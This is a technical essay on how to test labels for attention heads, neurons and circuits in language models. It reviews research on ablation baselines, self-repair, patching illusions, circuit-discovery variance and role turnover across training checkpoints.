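*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. The problem arises when a researcher publishes a hypothesis as a finding.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers should turn such intuitions into hypotheses that experiments could disprove. They were concerned partly because a neuron's selectivity had not reliably indicated its importance. In one study they review, networks whose neurons were more selective for particular classes generalised no better, and sometimes worse. In another, removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model hardly affected how well it detected sentiment. The evidence is mixed, though, because a third study found that removing neurons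 selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones.

Removing neurons from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons during training. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. With less selectivity, the networks mostly performed about as well, and some performed better.

To show what a good hypothesis looks like, they start from a very weak one and improve it in three steps. Applied to capitals, the steps look like this:

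| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Capital neurons are the foundation of the model's knowledge of capitals. | None, because "foundation" doesn't predict anything specific. |
| If capital neurons matter, some neurons will be more active on capitals than on other facts. | Finding no such neurons, which is very unlikely among 350,000. |
| If the model needs capital neurons, removing them will lower its accuracy on capitals. | No fall in accuracy. |
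| Removing capital neurons will lower accuracy on capitals in proportion to their selectivity, and by more than removing a direction spread across many neurons. | No fall, a fall unrelated to selectivity, or a larger fall from removing the direction. |

Many labels based on activity go no further than the second row. The fourth row is much more informative because it also includes a rival explanation and the result that would favour that explanation.

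The prompts need similar care. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes a patching test for a neuron labelled "years", using prompts of the form "The year after Y is" with different years. The prompts also include words outside the label, such as "college". The model should do the task perfectly before the test, so that a failure is evidence against the label rather than a sign that the model can't do the task.

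## Testing a role label by intervention

Suppose a head is active whenever a model recalls a capital, and a researcher wants to call it a capital head. Removing the head tests whether it is necessary for recalling capitals. Inserting its output from a capital prompt into the model's run on another kind of prompt tests whether that output is sufficient to make capitals more likely. To test selectivity, the researcher also has to repeat both interventions on facts that shouldn't change if the label is right.

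Testing for selectivity is the best way to distinguish one role label from another. A head that the model needs for all text will pass a necessity test on capitals. A head that it needs only for facts about Canada will also pass if Canada is the country in the prompt.

| Label | Removing the component should harm | It should do little harm to |
|---|---|---|
| General | most text, whether or not it states a fact | no particular kind of text |
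| Relation | one relation, across subjects | other relations of the same subjects |
| Entity-selective | one subject, across relations | the same relations for other subjects |
| Fact-answer | one fact | the subject's other facts, and other facts with the same relation or answer |

Removing a component with the broader entity role from the OLMo-7B study should harm facts of many kinds, and text without facts rather less.

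### A worked example

Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so a necessity test needs a baseline. Li and Subramani remove a random set of components from outside the circuit they are testing, with the same number of heads and MLP layers. They define

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5. On a Boolean logic task, the same components recurred in most examples but had low necessity, so a component can recur often without mattering much more than a random one.

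In the invented results below, a researcher has replaced one head's output with its average over ordinary text. Each cell shows the fall in the log probability of the right answer. The number in brackets is the average fall for 20 random heads from the same layers.

| | has the capital | is on the continent | has the currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada** | 2.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| **France** | 1.8 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
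| **Egypt** | 2.4 (0.3) | 0.3 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.2) |

For capitals, removing the head lowers the log probability of the right answer by 2.1 on average, which divides the probability by about eight. Removing a random head divides it by about 1.2. On the other six facts, removing the head does little more damage than removing a random one. The damage is concentrated in the capitals column of the table, so the head looks like a relation head for capitals.

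Two more sets of prompts change the conclusion. On "The seat of government of Canada is in" and similar paraphrases, the fall is 1.9, so the head doesn't depend on the word "capital". But on prompts about company headquarters, whose answers are also cities, the fall is 1.7, compared with 0.2 for random heads. The researcher then inserts the head's output from the Canada prompt into "Canada has the currency", and the logits of "Ottawa", "Toronto" and "Paris" all rise by about the same amount.

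The head therefore helps the model answer with a city, and other components determine which city. "City head" fits all these results, so it is a better label than "capital head", which fits only the grid. The most important relation head that Chughtai and colleagues found for England's capital looked similar.

### What to put in the component's place

A component always has some output, so removing it means replacing that output with something else. Suppose a head's output along one direction is about 5 on ordinary text and 6 on prompts about capitals.

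| Replacement | Value | Change on a capital prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Average over ordinary text | 5 | −1 |
| Average over other capital prompts | 6 | 0 |

Zeroing the head can make a specialised head look general, because it also removes the 5 that later layers receive on all text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a component's output with its average deletes only the information that varies across the reference prompts. Capital prompts all share the relation, so averaging over them would make a true relation head seem to do nothing. The average should come from prompts about other relations when testing a relation label, and from prompts about other subjects when testing an entity-selective label. The same applies to resampling, which uses the component's output on another prompt chosen at random.

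Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm from ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component supplied. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or push later layers into states that never occurred in training. For example, replacing a head's output on a prompt about Canada with its output on a prompt about France removes information about Canada but also adds evidence for France.

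To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement value that does the least harm. They tested this on the name task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "John gave a drink to" with the other person's name. For the median component, this constant did 11% as much harm as zeroing, 33% as much as averaging and 18% as much as resampling. None of these replacements carries information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra harm from the other three methods to spoofing.

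The search requires a training run for the components under test. Like an average, it can also hide a relation head. If every prompt in the search is about a capital, the least harmful constant may itself signal to later layers that the answer is a capital.

The choice of replacement matters much more in some experiments than in others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for mathematical word problems. Performance on the problems fell by 40.6% with zeroing and 36.3% with averaging. Removing five random heads lowered performance by 6.0%, with a standard deviation almost as large, so the result is strong with either replacement.

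In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), setting the selected units to an average value lowered accuracy on grammar tests by 7.88%, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%. Without the random control, the effect specific to the selected units would have seemed nearly four times as large. The average was taken over all units in all layers, so few units received their own usual value, which may explain why changing even random units lowered accuracy so much.

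Some experimenters reverse or amplify an activation rather than only removing it, as Yona and colleagues did with the Obama neuron. If a neuron's activation normally lies between 0 and 4, multiplying 4 by −3 gives −12, which later layers have never received from that neuron. Li and Janson didn't test reversal, but their argument about spoofing applies more strongly here, because the harm might come from the unusual value rather than the loss of the neuron. A researcher who reverses a neuron should therefore report its range on ordinary text and apply the same multiplier to random neurons with similar activations.

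### Self-repair

A necessity test can also fail for a component whose label is right. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer, then replaced the layer's output with its outputs on other prompts and measured how far the answer's logit fell.

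Removing a layer should lower the right answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, because the removal can also disrupt later layers. For most layers, the logit fell by less. Removing attention layer 18 on one prompt, for instance, made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less when attention had raised it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit might appear to add only 0.3.

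Earlier researchers had seen something similar in GPT-2 small and suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as a general explanation, because they saw the effect in a model trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text. Their measure is

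self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was found in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes removing a helpful head raised the right answer's logit. Assuming a fixed rate of repair therefore won't correct an ablation result.

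Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. The final normalisation step divides the stream by a number *s* that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so *s* falls to *s*′ and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds,

change in the logit = (*s*/*s*′ − 1) × original logit + (*s*/*s*′) × change in direct contribution

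If the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct contributions. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zeroing the head always reduced *s*, while resampling it reduced *s* 91% of the time.

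Measuring the right answer's lead over a rival largely avoids this problem, because the ratio then multiplies the lead and not the whole logit. With a lead of 2, the same 2% change would restore only 0.04.

Backup heads are harder to deal with. In the name task, three heads in GPT-2 small are largely responsible for writing the correct name. That name's lead over the other name is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by just 0.28 because eight other heads take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

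Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the main heads. They then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A head is probably a backup if removing it does nothing in the intact model but a lot of damage once the main heads are gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at separating the eight known backups from other heads, while the best standard measure from the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage to the output, the ranking's score fell to about 0.40, so the method detects backups for particular heads and not just a general response to damage.

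They also prove that a fully dormant backup head can look identical to an irrelevant head in the intact model, whether one measures its activation, its gradient or the effect of removing it. The method requires the researcher to know the main heads already. A head that matters only after others are removed should be labelled a backup for writing names, because calling it simply a "name head" would misdescribe what it does in normal use.

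What looks like repair can also be a side effect of normal processing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families without removing anything. In five of them, including OLMo and Llama 3, each layer's output tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, if the two outputs are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Further interventions showed that a layer cancels more when the previous layer's output is larger.

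In such models, removing a component also removes the next layer's cancellation of it, so the net loss is smaller than the component's direct contribution. Direct logit attribution would then overstate what the component adds in the intact model, and the ablation result may be more accurate. GPT-2 and the Phi models showed no such pattern, so findings about self-repair in GPT-2 small may not apply to other models.

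### The contrast prompt

Activation patching takes replacement values from a second prompt, which avoids arbitrary values but makes the result depend on the choice of prompt. Ferrando and Voita showed this with the greater-than task, in which a model reads a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. An earlier study had used patching to find the heads responsible, with second prompts in which the first year ended in 01.

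Ferrando and Voita traced information flow routes for both kinds of prompt and found the same heads active in each. This makes sense, since the model still has to avoid 00 after a year ending in 01. When they changed 01 to 00, no number was too low, and the heads known for this task became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on which template the researcher chooses.

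But their evidence concerns activity in routes, not the effects of patches. A head can be active on both prompts while carrying different information, such as a lower limit of 32 in one and 01 in the other. Patching between the prompts can detect that difference, but comparing activity can't. So the 01 prompt is still suited to finding heads that carry the limit, while the 00 prompt is suited to finding heads that are active only when there is a limit to apply.

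To test a role label, the contrast prompt should change whatever the label names and as little else as possible.

Experimenters who corrupt a prompt with random noise, as in causal tracing, must also choose how much noise to add. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested noise strengths from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. The components that seemed important changed with the noise strength, and agreement between the resulting circuits varied most at around 0.2.

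### Patching a single direction

Researchers sometimes replace only a component's value along one direction, rather than its whole activation, when they think a layer encodes something, such as the country, along that direction. They often find the direction by training it to change the model's answer, and this method is disputed.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that such a patch can work by switching on a path that the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It has three hidden units, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third.

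| Input | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| 1, patched from 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first unit reflects the input but has no connection to the output. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero without the patch. The input normally reaches the output through the third unit, which the patch does not change. Yet the patched network outputs 5, because the difference in the first unit has activated the second. The patch therefore appears to act on the place where the network stores its input, even though it does not.

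Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. On the name task, patching one direction in an MLP layer cut the right name's lead by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the patch cut the lead by only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the lead. Removing the corresponding part made much less difference for a direction in the residual stream, where the patch cut the lead by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% afterwards. In the larger GPT2-XL, they trained directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and removing the ignored part stopped these from working too.

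In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that these cases result from ordinary geometry. Activations usually vary partly in directions that have no effect through the later weights, so even a correct direction may include a part with no effect. They apply the test to the third hidden unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching along only the part of it that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct answer would count as an illusion by this test.

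That figure depends on the direction's length. Removing the ignored part shortens the direction, and if one rescales the direction to its original length, the patch gives the full 5. But the same is true of the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in a network this small.

Wu and colleagues make stronger objections to the experiments. The patch that cut the lead by 46.7% changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In the factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A search with that much freedom can easily find a direction that makes the model output "Rome", so its success is little evidence of how the model recalls where landmarks are.

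Both sides expect such directions to be common, and much of their disagreement is about whether to call them illusions. If patching a direction changes the answer but patching the whole component doesn't, the component probably doesn't carry the information in normal use. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the component could instead hold two real signals that cancel out, but they think this unlikely in so many layers. Anyone who trains a direction should also test it on facts not used in training.

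The dispute also bears on the finding by Hase and colleagues that causal tracing doesn't predict which layer is best to edit. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. Over a range of middle layers in GPT2-XL, they could closely imitate the effect of a ROME edit by intervening on a single direction. To score an edit, they used

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after − its probability before) / (1 − its probability before)

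A score of 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. Every score was below 0.001 without the part of the direction that the output weights ignore. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new path through a layer, even if that layer played no part in recalling the old fact.

### Whether another researcher would find the same components

Many role labels start from an automated search for a circuit, and the search may give a different result on a new sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of patching single connections in GPT-2 small. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. With only 12 facts, the size of the smallest relations in the OLMo-7B study, the average would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 30%. Most searches use fast gradient estimates instead, and the standard deviation of these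 often exceeded the average, which would raise the margin to nearly 60% or more.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. The Jaccard index, the usual measure of agreement between two circuits, is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three models, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

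The search method can affect which components a circuit includes more than the task does. Li and Subramani compared two methods of estimating effects and found that their circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Prompt wording is another source of disagreement. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that prompts with different templates activate different circuits. When they searched for a circuit for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task, the templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap. Their improved search method gave results at least as stable under resampling as the standard method's, and often more so, but it couldn't remove the difference between templates, which lies in the model. They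 doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

Méloux and colleagues got a milder result, an overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased datasets. They averaged over whole datasets, which may smooth out differences between individual prompts, and they didn't paraphrase the agreement task. When labelling a capital head, it is safer to run the tests separately for each template.

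In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices at once on the name task in GPT-2 small, including the type of ablation and the measure of success. Every option came from published work, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 48% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

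The 4% overlap is low partly because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit with 10 can't have an overlap above 0.1% with one of 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed on whether the behaviour was in early, middle or late layers. Random circuits differed in 38% of pairs, so the searches were more consistent than chance on this question, but not by much. The study covers one small model and one task.

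More stable searches are possible, at least for image recognition. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between runs with different random seeds. This stability doesn't show that only one circuit fits. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data might reduce, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations would fit the behaviour equally well even with unlimited data. Earlier work had argued that the usual criteria for a good circuit allow several such explanations. The instability Méloux and colleagues measured is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

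A single label may still be more reliable than the circuit around it. Méloux and colleagues point out that their measure weights weak and strong connections equally, so circuits that otherwise differ could share a stable core. A researcher with one candidate head can check its label by resampling the facts 100 times, repeating the necessity and selectivity tests under two or three types of ablation, and reporting how often the head passes.

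## Checking whether a label holds across training and models

A role label describes one set of weights. Developers of open models often publish checkpoints (copies saved during training), so researchers can repeat the labelling at each checkpoint and see whether a head keeps its role. They can also repeat it on another model, although head 5 in layer 10 of one model has no particular connection to the head in the same position in another.

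### Forty checkpoints of OLMo-7B

Hakimi and colleagues labelled the heads of OLMo-7B at 40 checkpoints, taken after 20 billion to 838 billion tokens of training text, and in the final model, which was trained on 2,731 billion. Active heads rose from 113 to 423 and general heads from 94 to 233, so the share of active heads that were general fell from 83% to 55%. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that heads take on broad roles first and diversify later.

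The study measures stability as the overlap (Jaccard index) between the heads that have a role at a checkpoint and those that have it in the final model. This is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose heads A, B, C and D have a role at a checkpoint, and C, D, E, F, G and H have it at the end. The overlap is 2/8 = 0.25, although half of the early heads kept the role. The overlap falls when the set grows, even if no head leaves it. If all 94 early general heads had stayed general, their overlap with the final 233 would still have been only 0.40.

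A transition table shows heads that leave a role separately from heads that join it. Suppose that, of ten relation-answer heads, seven keep their label at the next checkpoint, one becomes general, one becomes fact-answer and one becomes deactivated. The row for relation-answer heads is then 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Hakimi and colleagues pooled such counts over all pairs of consecutive checkpoints.

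| Role at one checkpoint | General next | Entity next | Relation-answer next | Fact-answer next | Deactivated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.95** | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Entity | 0.21 | **0.45** | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Relation-answer | 0.11 | 0.02 | **0.72** | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Fact-answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | **0.48** | 0.29 |
| Deactivated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | **0.96** |

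A fact-answer head has a 29% chance of being deactivated at the next checkpoint, while a deactivated head has a 3% chance of becoming a fact-answer head. But there are so many deactivated heads that, over the whole run, moves from deactivated to fact-answer outnumbered moves the other way by 763 to 588. The number of specialised heads could therefore grow even as individual heads kept losing their roles.

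Specialised heads that stayed active tended to move towards broader roles. The labelling rule makes this likely for any head whose activity increases. A head that appears for one capital, then for two, then for most tokens will be relabelled from fact-answer to relation-answer to general, even if it is only doing the same thing more strongly.

The fact-answer set had the highest turnover. Its overlap with the final set was about 0.2 at the last checkpoint before the final model. However, that checkpoint was taken after 838 billion tokens, with 69% of training still to come.

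The published counts for the narrow roles don't quite match the recorded role switches. Applying every switch to the counts at the first checkpoint gives 233 general heads at the end, as reported, but 118 relation-answer and 79 fact-answer heads instead of 78 and 99. The reported overlap of 0.2 agrees better with the switches, which imply that 28 of 72 fact-answer heads kept the role and 51 others joined, for an overlap of 28 / (72 + 51) = 0.23.

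MLP layers changed labels much less. Most were general from the start, several became relation-answer layers when accuracy passed 80%, and layers from the middle of the network upwards almost never switched. Hakimi and colleagues' two caveats about MLP layers, the high threshold and the pooling of neurons, apply here too. Pooling could also hide turnover, since a layer can stay active while the active neurons within it change.

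### How much of the turnover is real

A head's label can change even if what the head does stays the same. In 160 sentences of ten tokens each, a head's general score rises by about 0.0006 when the head appears in the route for one more token. That increase would turn a relation-answer head with a general score of 0.0998 into a general head. Fact-answer labels are even more sensitive, because one appearance can create or remove them.

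Such fluctuations could produce an overlap as low as the one in OLMo-7B. Suppose 240 heads never change, but each has a one in three chance of getting the fact-answer label in any measurement. Two measurements would each label about 80 heads, and about 27 heads would get the label both times. The overlap would be 27 / (80 + 80 − 27) = 0.20.

The switch counts suggest that something like this accounts for part of the turnover. Of the 72 fact-answer heads at the last checkpoint, 39% had the same role in the final model, 1,893 billion tokens later. Between neighbouring checkpoints, usually 21 billion tokens apart, 48% kept the role, only 9 percentage points more even though the interval was about 90 times shorter. If heads had changed roles permanently at the rate seen between neighbouring checkpoints, a former fact-answer head would have been hardly more likely than any other head to have the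 role in the final model, where only about 8% of all heads had it.

Many heads therefore seem to move in and out of the role repeatedly. Heads may also have changed more slowly late in training, so this comparison can't show how much of the movement is measurement noise.

A repeat measurement on one checkpoint would help show how much of the turnover between checkpoints is real. Running the same prompts again gives identical labels, so the repeat has to vary something that shouldn't matter to the role, such as the wording of the template. If two wordings gave fact-answer sets with an overlap of 0.25, an overlap of 0.2 between checkpoints would be little evidence of change, but if the two wordings gave 0.9, most of the turnover would be real. OLMo-7B's developers also saved a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens for the first part of training, so a researcher could compare checkpoints much closer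 together than the 21-billion-token gap used here.

The overlap between circuits found at two checkpoints should be compared with the overlap between circuits found from different prompt samples on an unchanged model, rather than with a perfect score of 1. Wu and colleagues drew four separate samples of 1,000 prompts for an unchanged model, searched for a circuit with each, and computed the overlap for all six pairs. Méloux and colleagues found that importance scores vary from prompt to prompt even when measured exactly, so two samples will rarely give identical circuits.

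### Places, names and how often they occur

Hakimi and colleagues also compared two groups of relations. The location group has seven relations, which include official languages and sports as well as places. The name group has three relations whose answers are people (authors, film directors and chief executives). The model first ranked the right answer top for 80% of location facts after training on 104 billion tokens, but reached 80% for name facts only after 293 billion.

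They attribute the delay mainly to the difficulty of the task, since there are many more prominent people than prominent places for the model to choose from. But entities in the location group also occur far more often. Hakimi and colleagues counted an average of 92,154 occurrences per subject or answer in the location group and 2,001 in the name group, a ratio of 46 to 1.

A fact's frequency could explain much of the delay by itself. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, across six OLMo checkpoints, the probability of recalling a fact correctly rose roughly with the logarithm of its frequency. The relationship appeared early and strengthened during training.

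Frequency probably explains only part of the difference. Athletes and their sports average 31,585 occurrences, the fewest of any relation in the location group, yet the model learned them quickly. The number of possible answers may matter too, since there are few sports to choose from. The counts also include every mention of an entity, but learning a fact might depend more on how often its subject and answer occur together. Comparing facts about people and places whose subjects and answers occur together equally often could separate the two explanations.

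The gap affects how far one can trust the role labels at early checkpoints. An information flow route exists for an answer even if the model would not have given it, so a "fact-answer head" at an early checkpoint may belong to a fact that the model still gets wrong. This will happen more often with names. *LMEnt* (2025) found that its models both learned and forgot facts throughout training, so a model may get a fact right at one checkpoint and wrong at the next. Comparing only facts that the model recalls at both checkpoints would avoid the problem.

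It might also change another of the paper's findings. In layers 10 to 18, heads switched roles more often for name relations than for location relations. Hakimi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of names, but the same pattern could arise because name facts are learned more slowly or are less frequent.

### Turnover in other circuits

Evidence from other tasks shows that some turnover is real. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed induction heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends from the second "A" back to "B" and helps the model repeat it. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave "B" at least 50 times as much attention as a baseline of other positions.

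The heads that passed this test when the first induction heads appeared overlapped with the final sets by 0.33, 0.33 and 0.29. The final sets have only three or four heads, so one head makes a large difference. In OLMo 1B, no head dropped out, and the overlap was low only because others joined. But in OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1, which is too large a change for the threshold to explain. When the threshold was changed from 30 to 100, the overlaps stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

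Xu then tested whether heads that had lost the label still mattered by removing them. Removing three such heads from Pythia 1B at the point in training when the circuit formed lowered accuracy on the copying task by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them from the final model raised accuracy by 0.3 points, no more than expected by chance. By then, the three heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, as many heads do when they contribute little.

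The two OLMoE heads, by contrast, had stopped attending to "B" and instead attended from the second "A" to the first, an earlier step in the same copying process. Removing just one of them still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, from a baseline of only between about 4% and 5%. Removing random heads from the same layer had a much smaller effect. The model therefore still used that head for the task, even though its old label was wrong by then. Each model had only one training run, so different heads might have stopped performing their original roles in another run.

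The heads that matter most for a task can also change after the model has learned it. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1b and ten training runs of Pythia-410m. The models learned to choose the right verb in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are" within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and their accuracy changed little afterwards. In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about the subject's number at first. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so. None of the 11 models had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

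The neurons were more stable than the heads. For each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues found the smallest group of top-ranked neurons at the subject that accounted for at least half of the full effect on agreement, both when they removed the neurons and when they swapped their activations between singular and plural sentences. In Pythia-1b, this group had 21 neurons at step 18,000, and 18 of them were still in the group at the end of training. As the leading head changed, many neurons switched from working through the old head to working through the new one. The label "plural neuron" could therefore have stayed correct throughout, even as a more specific label such as "passes number to head 7 in layer 15" became false.

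These results come from interventions, so they are harder to dismiss as threshold effects than the OLMo-7B labels are. They also make the apparent stability of OLMo-7B's MLP layers more believable, though agreement is much simpler than recalling thousands of separate facts.

A head's contribution can change sign during training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) followed three heads in layer 7 of one model. One helped early in training, another was prominent at step 3,000, and the third still helped at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved the result.

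A model may keep using the same algorithm during training even when the heads that implement it change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work that followed Pythia models over 300 billion tokens and found that individual components changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A claim like "the model copies the subject's number to the verb position" is therefore more likely to hold at another checkpoint than a claim about which head does the copying.

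There is also some evidence that components start out general. Li and Subramani selected the most important 10% of heads and MLP layers for each example at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. In the first 32 billion tokens, 44% to 67% of the selected components recurred in at least 95% of a task's examples. Later in the main phase of training, the share was 0% to 26%. When the developers switched to a curated set of texts for the final phase, it rose to about 30% on a multiple-choice task and fell to 7% on the name task. Labels from a checkpoint just before that phase might therefore not describe the released model.

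### Attention architecture and concentrated circuits

Labels for single components often don't carry over to another model. The entity-selective neurons, for example, held up much better in Qwen2.5 than in other models. Even the number of heads that recall depends on may differ between models. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the type of attention matters more for this than model size.

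In standard attention, each head has its own matrices. In grouped-query attention, which many recent models use to save memory, several heads share the matrices that produce their keys, which affect where they attend, and their values, which affect what they copy. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. In each model, he removed heads in order of importance until accuracy on simple facts fell by 80%. He did this once with all the facts the model knew and once with only the facts that all three models in its family knew.

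| Model | Attention | Removals needed, all known facts | Removals needed, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | standard | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | standard | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | standard | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | grouped-query | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | grouped-query | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | grouped-query | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen and Pythia removals are not equivalent, because removing one shared key-value head in these Qwen models disables all six or seven heads that depend on it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that is half of the heads in a layer. A fairer comparison would remove six heads from the same Pythia layer at once. The choice of facts also changes the count greatly, from 4 to 93 for Pythia-6.9B. The paper gives the number of removals for Qwen2.5-0.5B as eight in one place and one in another.

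The Qwen results are also doubtful as evidence about recall. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical group is in the first layer, and removing heads from it also ruins the name task. By the tests for selectivity, the group therefore looks general. Venkatesh used randomly chosen heads from middle layers as a control for the name task. That control can't show whether removing the first-layer group damages the processing of text in general. Running the damaged model on ordinary text would be a better check.

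Grouped-query attention alone can't explain where recall happens either. LLaMA 3 models also use it, but Choe and colleagues traced recall in those models mainly to early MLP layers, not to early attention as in Qwen. MLP layer size, number of heads and vocabulary size didn't account for the difference. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data and tokenisers, and he gave them differently worded prompts. Settling whether the type of attention affects where recall happens would require two models that differ only in that respect.

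### Relation before entity

The order in which information takes effect seems to vary less between models. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested four models from three families with activation patching. Agarwal replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with the stream from another prompt at the same layer, and checked which answer the model gave.

For example, the model might be processing a prompt about the capital of France. If the inserted stream comes from a prompt about the language of France and the model answers "French", the insertion has transferred the relation. If it comes from a prompt about the capital of Japan and the model answers "Tokyo", the insertion has transferred the entity. Agarwal defined the onset of each effect as the first tested layer at which more than 40% of transfers succeeded, provided the next tested layer also exceeded 40%.

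| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation came first in every model, by 10 to 16 layers. The order held at all four thresholds from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap varied. In Llama-3.2-3B, it shrank from 12 layers to 4 when the threshold rose from 40% to 50%.

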